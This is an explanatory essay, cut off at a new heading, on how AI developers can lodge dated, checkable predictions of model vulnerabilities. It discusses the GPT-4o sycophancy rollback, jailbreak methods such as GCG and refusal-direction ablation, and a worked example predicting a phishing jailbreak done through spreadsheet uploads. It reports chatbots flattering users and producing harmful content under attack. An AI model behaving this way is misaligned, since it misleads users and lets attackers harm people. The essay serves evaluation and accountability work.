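# Recording Dated Predictions of AI Model Vulnerabilities So That Claims of Foresight Can Be Checked

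## What does it mean for a developer to say it saw a vulnerability coming?

Companies that build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, test each model before release, but users, journalists and outside researchers then find faults that the tests missed. When a fault becomes public, the developer sometimes makes a claim of foresight, meaning it says it had expected that fault. Outsiders can rarely check such a claim because any evidence for it is usually in the company's own messages and memos. A developer can make the claim checkable by writing down which faults it expects before release and storing the dated text somewhere it cannot change it without others noticing.

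Developers have reasons both to make such claims and to avoid them. Foreseeing a failure shows that a company's staff understand their model, so their warnings about the next one deserve more weight. But if a company says it foresaw a harm and released the model anyway, its opponents can use that against it. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and contend that harms to teenagers and the wider public were foreseeable. OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into the product. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on several subjects, including sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with whatever they say.

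### What a developer may have written before release

A model vulnerability is a repeatable condition (an attack, a kind of input, a setting) under which a model or its safeguards fail in a way the developer means to prevent. A strange answer that nobody can reproduce does not qualify. The best-known vulnerabilities are jailbreaks, prompts worded so that a model gives help it should refuse. Vulnerabilities can also occur without an attacker, as when a chatbot endorses a ruinous plan whenever the user sounds enthusiastic about it.

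Developers look for vulnerabilities by red-teaming, in which staff or outsiders deliberately try to make a model fail, before or after its release. People use the term loosely, and according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), it now covers both manual probing and automated methods that are hard to distinguish from ordinary safety benchmarks. Developers report some of the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its testing, limits and risks.

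Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot, and its staff have written three sentences about flattery. The first is "Our testers got the bot to praise a plainly bad business plan in 30 of 100 conversations." This is a finding, because it reports a vulnerability somebody has already observed. The second is "Within a month of release, outside testers will show that the bot praises bad plans more often than the last version did." This is a prediction, a dated statement about a result its author has not yet observed. The third, "The bot may sometimes flatter users," belongs on a general list of risks, because it names a kind of problem without making a claim that could turn out false.

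After a failure, a developer could present any of these sentences as foresight, but they deserve very different amounts of credit. A finding proves that the developer knew about the vulnerability, so the developer has to explain why it released the model. A general warning proves almost nothing, because such warnings nearly always come true. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human experts and attack algorithms consistently extract harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) points out that jailbreaks and other flaws also carry over from one company's system to another's. A developer could therefore write "determined users may jailbreak this model" without ever testing it, and be right. Predictions can still be useful, because red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities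 and a developer could say something informative about the ones its own testers have yet to find.

### Four parts of a claim of foresight

A claim of foresight has four parts, and an outsider with access to the right records can check each of them.

1. What did the developer expect? "We knew there were risks" could refer to almost anything. The expectation has to match the failure that occurred, and the match has to be visible in the words the developer used at the time.
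2. When did it write the expectation down? The text must predate the failure, and someone other than the developer must be able to confirm this. Scientists handle the same problem with preregistration, which means lodging a hypothesis with a registry before they collect data. A developer that wants to keep its text private for a while can publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and reveal the text later.
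3. What else did it predict at the time? A company that listed two hundred possible failures and saw one of them happen has shown much less than a company that listed three. Nobody can tell these companies apart if each produces only the prediction that came true.
4. What did it do about it? A developer that expected a serious failure would normally test for it, delay the release, add a safeguard or warn users. If it did none of these, either few people inside believed the prediction or the company accepted the risk.

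A developer that takes its own prediction seriously may fix the fault, and then the predicted failure never happens. It can get credit for preventing the failure only if there is a record of the fix.

### Why an honest memory is not enough

Asking the people who worked on a model whether they foresaw a vulnerability produces poor evidence, even though most of them would probably answer honestly. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how strongly they had expected it, an error that psychologists call hindsight bias.

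*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) measured the error in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972 and Moscow that May, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students at two Israeli universities to give a probability, from 0 to 100%, to each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, without warning, they asked the students to fill in the same probabilities again. Students who had forgotten a figure were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The second questionnaire listed the outcomes in a new order so that nobody could rely on remembering where an answer had been. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

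About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Based on a line fitted to the median answers, students who had given an event a 10% chance would remember giving it about 58% if they thought it had occurred. The effect was much weaker for events they thought had not occurred, where 57% of students remembered giving lower figures than they had, a share that chance could easily produce.

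The students also misremembered their forecasts in a way that hid most of the surprises. They believed that 10% of the outcomes they had originally rated impossible had happened, along with 16% of those they had rated at 5%. Of the outcomes they remembered rating below 30%, they believed almost none had happened.

After the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts what they would have predicted. These students erred in the same direction about as often as those who had written forecasts. Writing down a prediction therefore does little to protect the writer's memory of it, so an AI developer checking a claim of foresight has to read the original document.

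It can be reasonable to raise a probability estimate after the event, as Fischhoff and Beyth acknowledge. A person who draws a blue ball from an urn of unknown mixture has good reason to think that blue was more likely than it had seemed. An engineer who watches a model fail can likewise conclude that the failure had been probable all along, but the failure does not change what she wrote beforehand.

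The study has limits as evidence about AI companies. The subjects were students with nothing at stake, and only about half of those who made forecasts were in class for the second round, though the researchers posted questionnaires to the rest. Professionals might do better. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence sees the same tendency among intelligence analysts, who rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow, but this is an insider's impression, not a measurement. Unlike the students, AI developers have a commercial and legal interest in what they remember. Bernstein et al. (2016) credit the Nixon study and another by Fischhoff with starting the scientific study of hindsight bias.

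### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI began to roll out a new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once about its absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

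OpenAI's explanation changed over the following days. On the Monday, one of its model designers blamed a system message with unintended effects (VentureBeat, 2025). *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first full statement, blamed too much weight on short-term user feedback. Only its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentioned that some testers had had doubts. One would expect some change during an investigation, but the testers had these doubts before the launch, so at least some people in the company already knew of them.

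According to the 2 May account, in the last stage of training the developer scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The April update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, together with others that had looked beneficial individually, weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains more generally that a model can learn to exploit the quirks of the people who rate it, so that its answers look better without improving.

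OpenAI reported that its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release decision. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm done by malicious users. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them had indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched anyway because of the users' reactions, and afterwards called this the wrong decision.

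OpenAI wrote that it had not caught the problem before launch, but also that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that the testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important". Those remarks amount to a partial claim of foresight, so the four questions apply to them.

OpenAI's account includes little about what the company expected. The testers' phrase "slightly off" doesn't identify a behaviour, and it would have fitted a model that was too curt as well as one that was too fawning. It was also an observation, not a prediction, because the testers were already using the model. The discussions of sycophancy belong with the general list of risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. Such a rule records how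 a developer wants its model to behave, not whether it expects the model to comply. The only expectation specific to this update that OpenAI reports is that it would be "fairly subtle", which is why the company did not announce it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard a stronger version from OpenAI employees. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found the update off. The two reporters describe the update as too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, staff had identified the exact failure. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although both could be true if the channel was not part of the formal testing.

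The disagreement depends on dates and wording, and neither side has produced a dated document from the time. OpenAI published its account a week after the release and quoted nothing written before it. The employees' recollections appeared in November 2025, when the episode was already notorious, and memory is unreliable under those conditions. Slack messages carry timestamps, so the channel could show what the team wrote and when. The reporters say the channel existed before the release, but they give no date and reproduce none of its messages.

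It is also unclear how much of the problem was new. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and these included the March version the company had just restored. Some of what worried staff in April may therefore have been a fault they had already seen in a released model. OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, and by then a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harms among ChatGPT users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

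There is no public record of what else staff had predicted. OpenAI says it had released five major updates aimed at personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but not how often testers said that a candidate felt off and users then liked it. If testers said so every time, their doubts about the April version carried no information, but if they said so only about that version, the company ignored a good signal. OpenAI mentions other worries, about tone and style, but doesn't list them.

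OpenAI released the update without testing it for sycophancy or announcing it. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on its own. After rolling the update back, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, letting behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and publishing the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. Known limitations are problems already found, and none of these commitments requires staff to write down what they expect to go wrong.

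Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI employee who worked on policy research, made a much bolder claim to the same reporters, that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She has more evidence than the testers of 2025. When Replika, an app for making chatbot companions, ran on OpenAI's technology around 2020, she tested how that technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. But Krueger tested a model that predated ChatGPT. The reporters describe the memos but do not quote them, so we can't tell from their account whether anyone also predicted what would happen to people who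 used a chatbot built to keep them coming back.

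## What must a prediction say to be specific enough to count?

A prediction counts as evidence of foresight only if a stranger who reads it after the event can tell whether it came true. A developer about to release a chatbot might write, "We expect users to find ways around our safeguards." Like the general warnings on a list of risks, this prediction is very unlikely to turn out false.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how vague wording lets forecasters avoid being proved wrong. "Might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. A forecaster whose prediction looks wrong can also say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. An author can rule out these excuses in advance by giving a numerical probability, a threshold that separates happening from almost happening, and a closing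 date.

A checkable prediction of a model vulnerability needs eight fields:

1. the model snapshot (the exact dated version) and the version of its safeguards;
2. the failure;
3. the conditions and effort that produce it;
4. the measure and the threshold;
5. the probability the author gives it;
6. the time window;
7. who judges;
8. what happens in unclear cases.

### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters test whether a question is clear enough by imagining someone who knows the whole future and asking whether that person could answer yes or no without first asking what the question means. Metaculus, a website where people publish probability forecasts, recommends this test in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* and credits it to Tetlock. Ronald Howard had already written about a "clarity test" in his article *Decision Analysis* (1988). Howard's clairvoyant can read every future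 newspaper and every measuring instrument. In his later teaching, he added that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgment.

Howard's clairvoyant could recite every reply a chatbot will ever give, but lacks the judgment to say which replies are harmful. A prediction about harmful replies therefore has to define "harmful" with a rule that somebody can apply to the text of a reply.

Metaculus gives examples of questions that have trouble meeting its guidelines. One is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because nobody has said how to tell one AI goal from another. Another is whether the United States will decline as a world power. The guidelines suggest replacing that question with several narrower ones, such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. The narrower questions have clear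 answers, but none is quite what the questioner wanted to know. A developer that makes its predictions checkable has the same problem, since any single checkable prediction will cover only a small part of what "ways around our safeguards" could mean.

A question can also have a clear answer without testing what its author meant to test. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people who write technical forecasting questions, lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the common faults. For example, a prediction that "users will bypass our filter" would come true if the filter crashed for an hour, even though its author had clever attacks in mind.

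### Rewriting the sentence field by field

Suppose the developer's staff trained the new chatbot to refuse harmful requests by showing it ordinary typed messages and hardly any uploaded files. One engineer suspects that it will write things in a spreadsheet that it would refuse to write in a chat. She wants to turn "We expect users to find ways around our safeguards" into a prediction that a clairvoyant could settle.

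**Model and safeguards.** "Our safeguards" is ambiguous because a commercial chatbot usually combines a trained model with a system prompt and with filters that scan requests and replies. The developer can change any of these parts without changing the product's name. While OpenAI was undoing its sycophantic update, a prediction about "GPT-4o" could have referred to different systems within two days. The engineer therefore names the snapshot, the system prompt and the filter by version. She also gets the developer to keep that combination available, so that a test can still show whether she was right about the original if the company patches the fault.

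**Failure.** "Find ways around" doesn't describe anything the chatbot does, so she picks phishing emails, which pose as a trusted organisation to steal passwords or card numbers. A reply counts as a failure if it contains an email that poses as a named bank and asks the reader for a password or card number.

**Conditions and effort.** The original sentence sets no limit on what users may try. If each independent try has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A prediction that leaves out the number of attempts can come true just because someone kept trying. Access matters too, since a person with a copy of the model's internal parameters can do far more to it than a person typing into an app. The engineer specifies an ordinary account and one attempt per request.

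**Measure and threshold.** A single success by one user would satisfy the original sentence. The engineer instead lists 200 requests for phishing emails and predicts that at least 50 will succeed when the tester puts them in a spreadsheet. She states the threshold as a count because a percentage would invite argument. Even if the chatbot's true failure rate were exactly 25%, the count would typically vary by about six in either direction from run to run. A result of 47 would miss the threshold of 50, but if she had predicted a rate of 25%, she could claim that the true rate was probably 25% anyway.

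She also predicts that at most 10 of the same 200 requests will succeed as typed messages. She adds this second number because the spreadsheet test would also succeed if the chatbot were bad at refusing phishing requests in general.

**Probability.** "We expect" could mean anything from a slight leaning to near certainty, so the engineer writes 60%. This is her confidence that the whole prediction will come true, while 50 out of 200 is the failure rate she predicts for the chatbot. "A 25% risk of jailbreaks" could mean either.

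A prediction needs a time window with a start and an end. The engineer has to record the prediction before anyone runs the test, and the test has to finish by a fixed date. Metaculus tells its authors to give a time zone, which can prevent disputes about results that arrive around midnight.

She could have predicted that somebody would publish a spreadsheet attack within three months, and checking that would need no special test. But the outcome depends partly on how many people look for the attack and whether they publish, so a failed prediction might mean only that nobody had tried. Commissioning a test costs money, but its result depends much more on the chatbot.

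A prediction must say who will judge its outcome. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can decide how a question came out, and the guidelines tell authors not to reserve that power for themselves. An outside judge is even more important for an AI developer, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The engineer therefore names a laboratory and gives it a written rule to apply.

**Unclear cases.** Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* argues that removing all ambiguity is seldom feasible, but that ambiguity causes forecasters fewer problems when it is less likely to arise. Ambiguity grows with time, because the world has longer to change in ways the question did not anticipate, so the engineer's short window helps. She also settles the most likely borderline cases in advance, such as a phishing email that comes with a warning attached, and names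 a second laboratory in case the first one drops out.

Forecasting platforms sometimes void a question that has become unclear, so that it resolves neither way, as *Types of specification problems in forecasting* explains. A developer could misuse that rule to escape a prediction that was about to fail. The developer therefore has to write the grounds for voiding a prediction into its original text, and a voided prediction has to stay on the record, where readers can count it.

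The finished prediction looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Snapshot of 1 March, system prompt 14, filter version 6. The developer keeps this combination available until testing ends. |
| Failure | The reply contains an email that poses as a named bank and asks the reader for a password or card number. |
| Conditions and effort | A tester with an ordinary account uploads a spreadsheet with an empty column and asks the chatbot to fill it. One attempt per request. |
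| Measure and threshold | At least 50 of the 200 listed requests succeed in the spreadsheet, and at most 10 of the same 200 succeed as typed messages. |
| Probability | 60% |
| Time window | The developer lodges the prediction by 9 March. Testing runs from 10 March to 9 April and ends at midnight UTC. |
| Judge | Laboratory A. Two of its staff read every reply and a third settles disagreements. |
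| Unclear cases | An email with a warning attached counts. An email that names no bank does not. If Laboratory A cannot finish in time, Laboratory B has 30 more days. If neither finishes, the prediction is void and stays on the record. |

The entry is now specific enough for a clairvoyant to answer yes or no, but attackers could also use it to find the fault. Metaculus avoids launching questions that pose a significant risk of this kind, and its guidelines give technical vulnerabilities that could compromise systems as an example. A developer can avoid this risk by publishing only a hash of the entry until it has fixed the fault.

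### What a hit is worth

A prediction can pass the clairvoyance test and still be weak evidence of foresight. "Within a year of release, at least one person will publish a prompt that makes our chatbot write a phishing email" can be clearly judged true or false, but it will almost certainly come true. To judge how much foresight a correct prediction shows, an outsider needs its base rate, meaning how often a prediction of that kind would come true if its author had no special knowledge.

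The outsider can combine the two chances into a likelihood ratio, the chance of a hit for an informed author divided by the chance of a hit for an uninformed one:

likelihood ratio = P(hit | informed) / P(hit | uninformed)

The ratio shows how far a hit should move the outsider's opinion of the author. The outsider starts with a probability that the author has real insight into the model, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.

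Suppose the prediction about a published prompt comes true 99% of the time for an informed author and 95% of the time for an uninformed one. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. A correct prediction then raises the odds that the author was informed from 0.25 to 0.26, and the probability from 20% to a little under 21%, so it is very weak evidence of foresight.

The engineer gives the spreadsheet prediction 60%. Suppose a well-read outsider who knew nothing about how the company trained the chatbot would have given it 5%. The ratio is 12, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 3 and the belief rises from 20% to 75%.

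The engineer earns this much credit because she risked being wrong. Before the test, an outsider who gives her a 20% chance of having insight should expect the prediction to come true only 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.05). If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.95, and the outsider's belief drops from 20% to about 10%. A failed easy prediction would lower that belief further, to about 5%, but would happen only about one time in 25. A developer that cares mainly about its reputation will therefore prefer easy predictions, so outsiders have to ask about the base rate.

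Base rates are hard to determine. Somebody could run the same spreadsheet test on the developer's earlier models, or on its competitors' models, and count how many reached the threshold. Or the developer could show the question, without the engineer's reasoning, to a few outside specialists and record their probabilities on the same day. A third option is a simple rule, such as assuming that the new model will do as well as the last one. Such rules are often hard to beat. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions about political and economic events and had difficulty beating simple statistical models.

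This figure depends heavily on the estimated base rate. If the spreadsheet prediction had a base rate of 20%, because other companies' chatbots had already failed the same way, the ratio would fall to 3 and a hit would raise the outsider's belief only to 43%. At a base rate of 30%, a hit would raise it to 33%. A developer can make its own prediction look impressive by quoting a low base rate. It should therefore put the estimate and the method behind it on record with the 60% before the test, so that critics can dispute them before anyone knows the outcome.

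An author can usually lower the base rate by adding detail, since fewer uninformed guesses will match. But detail also makes the author less likely to be right, so it helps only if it lowers an uninformed author's chances more than an informed author's. How much detail a prediction can usefully include depends on how precisely anyone can foresee vulnerabilities.

The likelihood ratio can't show where the author's knowledge came from. Suppose the engineer had quietly run the spreadsheet test a week earlier and seen it succeed. Her chance of a hit would be close to 100%, the ratio would be about 20, and she would look more insightful than if she had reasoned her way to the answer, even though she was reporting a finding as a prediction. Outsiders can detect this only if the company also keeps records of what it had already tested. The 75% applies only if the engineer made no other predictions.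 If she did, outsiders have to score them all together.

### When has an attack succeeded?

The engineer's rule for counting a failure was fairly easy to write because a phishing email has recognisable parts. For many other kinds of harm, competent people and programs reach different verdicts on whether an attack worked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much these differences affect published results.

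A review of red-teaming research searched major conferences and archives in June 2025 and found 433 papers, of which 76 met its criteria. Sixty-six of the 76 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that some evaluator judged successful. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging program. Readers would often have to consult another paper or the program's instructions to find out what "success" meant.

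A later experiment by Wan and colleagues held the chatbots' replies fixed and varied only the judge. They took the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard set, and used two attacks on each of two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GCG automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when an attacker adds it to the request. Refusal-direction ablation removes the part of the model's internal workings that produces refusals. This produced 2,080 replies.

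Eight evaluators judged the replies. One counted a reply as a successful attack if it contained none of 37 phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Three were classifiers built to detect unsafe text. The other four used GPT-4o as the judge, each with its own instructions. The paper's first author also read all 1,040 replies to the GCG attack and labelled them under a written rule. The table gives the share of GCG attacks that each judge counted as successful. The last column uses a test case that does not come from the paper, the prediction that "GCG will succeed on at least 5% of requests to Llama-3".

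| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Prediction true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% | Yes, by an exact tie |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | Yes |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | Yes |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | No |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | Yes |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria stated | 4.6% | 4.6% | No |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria stated | 4.4% | 5.2% | Yes |
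| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, criteria stated | 6.3% | 6.2% | Yes |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria stated | 4.4% | 4.6% | No |

The prediction would have been true according to five of the eight evaluators and false according to the other three. The human reader counted 26 successes in 520, which is exactly 5%, so by that count the prediction would have been true if it said "at least 5%" and false if it said "more than 5%". A developer free to choose its evaluator afterwards could have claimed that its prediction came true or denied that the failure had reached the level it warned about.

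All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human reader counted as successes. Whether a threshold close to the true rate is met therefore depends almost entirely on the disputed replies.

Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm. One reply to a request for fake news was an absurd story about pirates demanding their victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges classified it as parody. Some of the disagreement came from errors. For example, OpenAI Moderation, which looked only at the reply, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The rest came from scoring choices made after the judgment. On the scale of 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate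 of 4.6%, while counting only the top score, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%.

The choice of judge could change which model looked weaker. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier, at 4.4% against 1.9%, but the gap was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Llama-3 looked more vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation, at 7.7% against 3.5%, and that gap remained significant after the correction. Human labels showed little difference between the models. The result of a prediction such as "the new model will be easier to jailbreak than the old one" can therefore depend on the judge.

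The type of attack affected success rates far more than the choice of judge. Refusal-direction ablation succeeded 66% to 97% of the time, while GCG succeeded in a few per cent of cases on the same models and requests. A good prediction states the attack, the access it requires and the judge, but omitting the attack and access leaves much more room for interpretation than omitting the judge.

The study used models that are old and small by the standards of 2026, English requests from one dataset, and human labels from a single person. Wan and colleagues treat those labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth. They also noticed that how well a written rule works depends on the knowledge of the person applying it. Someone who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Even with these limits, the study shows that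 the same replies can give different results under different reasonable judges, which is the point that matters for predictions.

Their labelling rule is a useful model for a developer. It separates whether the chatbot did what the request asked from whether the output could cause harm, and weighs the two by severity. For weapons or hacking, a reply counts if it provides steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, the content must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes don't count. They wrote the rule after a trial run on 520 other replies and finalized it before labelling the ones they reported. A developer can write a rule the same way, using an older model's replies, and include the finished rule in the prediction.

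If a program does the judging, the judge field has to contain more than the program's name. Wan and colleagues recommend that studies report the judge's instructions, version and cutoff score, and check the judge against a small sample labelled by people. They also suggest using more than one evaluator when comparing models. If a prediction uses several evaluators, its author has to state in the field for unclear cases what happens if they disagree.

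### How strict does the wording have to be?

Eight fields may seem excessive for recording an engineer's hunch. Psychologists have had a similar argument about how detailed preregistrations should be. Some researchers graded preregistrations and found most too vague, while others think the graders demanded detail that any competent reader could fill in.

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, argued that a preregistration should be "specific" (describing every phase of the research in detail), "precise" (open to only one interpretation) and "exhaustive" (explicitly ruling out doing anything else). They randomly sampled preregistrations in two formats from the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where scientists register studies. One format gave researchers minimal guidance. The other asked 26 detailed questions, and Center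 for Open Science staff reviewed the answers for completeness.

Two coders gave each document 0 to 3 points on each of 29 choices that a researcher could otherwise make after seeing the data. On the treatment of outliers (extreme data points), for example, a document earned 0 if it said nothing, 1 if its description was incomplete, and 2 if another person could follow its rules for identifying and handling them. It earned 3 only if it also said that the researchers would use no other method.

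The median score was 0.57 for the loose format and 0.81 for the detailed one, and no document scored above 1.47. The two coders agreed on the number of hypotheses in a document only 14% of the time. Bakker and colleagues concede that the low scores are partly due to their strict protocol, since a preregistration arguably rules out deviations by its nature. The researchers who wrote the preregistrations also chose their own format, so more careful researchers may have preferred the detailed one.

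*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by some of the same people, assessed 300 psychology studies. It found that preregistrations often lacked methodological detail and that researchers frequently departed from their plans without saying so. Longer templates typically made it easier for another researcher to carry out the study from its preregistration.

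Uri Simonsohn (2024) raised two main objections in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, a post on the blog Data Colada. The first was about the comparison between templates. About 85% of the OSF preregistrations in the sample came from a contest that offered $1,000 to researchers whose preregistrations passed a check for completeness, with a chance to revise any that fell short. The preregistrations on AsPredicted, a shorter template, came from ordinary published papers. The OSF documents may have scored higher only because someone had already screened them.

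The second complaint was that the graders read each document in isolation. They gave no credit for details that a preregistration supplied by referring to another paper, even when the study replicated that paper. They also marked documents down for not stating the significance level or whether a test was two-sided, although nearly every published test in behavioural science is two-sided at the 5% level. Simonsohn examined the AsPredicted document with the worst score, equivalent to 8 out of 100. It stated the hypothesis (that circling "we" instead of "I" in a text improves spatial memory, especially among White participants), the outcome measure, the two conditions, the analysis and a target of 130 participants. He says this was enough to block the main ways of fishing for a positive result that he and his colleagues had simulated. He admits that the document gave no rule for excluding participants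 and did not describe the analysis clearly enough.

Both sides had a stake in the answer. Simonsohn helped design AsPredicted, and three of the people behind the 2020 study worked at the Center for Open Science, which ran the contest. His first complaint seriously weakens the comparison between templates, but it does not affect the finding that researchers often departed from their plans without saying so. The researchers he criticised replied that their paper made four other contributions his post did not address.

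For predictions of model vulnerabilities, the stricter side has the better case on any detail that decides the outcome. Simonsohn's appeal to context works because psychologists share conventions and because a published paper usually accompanies the preregistration. A reader who finds no significance level can safely assume 5%. Red-teaming has no such convention for what counts as success, as the 23 papers without a definition show, and a reader could easily guess wrong about an unnamed judge. A developer's prediction may also come without a paper. Its readers may be journalists or opposing lawyers, months later, and the developer has an incentive to favour the most flattering interpretation. Readers should follow the coders in the 2020 study and give no credit for anything the text leaves out.

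A prediction can meet the demand for exhaustiveness, which seems pedantic in psychology, with one sentence: "No other test, model version or judge counts towards this prediction." Without that sentence, a developer whose spreadsheet test failed could point to a similar attack that somebody found elsewhere and claim to have been broadly right.

Simonsohn is right, however, that preregistrations should be short. He wants them to contain only what helps a reader separate planned analyses from improvised ones, because people seldom read long documents. He notes that the graders' own preregistration ran to 6,247 words. The engineer's prediction needs fewer than 250 words. Her reasons for suspecting spreadsheets don't help anyone decide whether the prediction came true, so they can go in a separate dated memo.

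The developer can also use the coders' method to check the wording before lodging the prediction. It gives the text and a few invented test results, including some near the threshold, to two people who did not help write it. Each person separately decides whether the prediction came true for each result. If their answers differ, the engineer rewrites the field that caused the disagreement.

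## Can a vulnerability be predicted before anyone has found it?

The engineer who suspects spreadsheets can word her prediction perfectly and still be guessing. She gave it 60% because of something she knew about the chatbot's training, but that kind of knowledge may not help anyone foresee failures. If it doesn't, the correct predictions in a register will mostly be luck.

In 2024 Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, proposed a way to find out. In what he calls a prediction evaluation, a developer sees the results of one set of tests on a model and has to predict the results of another. His main example imagines a licensing system in which a developer needs a regulator's approval before it releases a high-risk model:

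1. The developer submits its model and its own test results. The regulator builds a new set of tests with the same kind of task but more varied inputs.
2. The regulator puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they cannot run the new tests.
3. It describes the new tests to them in detail.
4. For each test, it asks whether the model will succeed at the task, yes or no.
5. The staff hand in their answers.
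6. Somebody runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the answers.

Chan would treat a score near 50% as a sign that the developer doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release. But 50% is the right baseline only if the model succeeds on about half of the tests, and vulnerabilities are usually rarer than that. If a chatbot fails 5 of 100 tests, a developer that predicts "it will refuse" every time scores 95% without understanding the model. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. That comparison works for rare failures too, because the control group's score provides a measured baseline.

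Chan worries that a developer could run the tests first and report the results as predictions, and he expects developers to be most tempted to do this when a regulator sets the exercise. To prevent this, the regulator could describe the tests only in outline, keep some of them back, or limit the developer's time, computing power or access to the model. Each restriction also makes honest prediction harder, and Chan warns against rules so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model. A regulator also has good reason to punish a developer more for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it, but the developer may respond by overestimating everything.

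Chan is not sure the exercise is worth running. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them without predicting anything. He also suspects that accuracy may not vary enough between developers or between models for scores to be informative. If people generally cannot predict test results, every developer will do about as well as the control group, and the regulator will gain nothing by examining another developer. He offered no data on whether accuracy varies. Later research has mostly examined whether failures follow regularities that anyone could use to predict them, rather than comparing developers.

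### Extrapolating from a thousand requests to a hundred thousand

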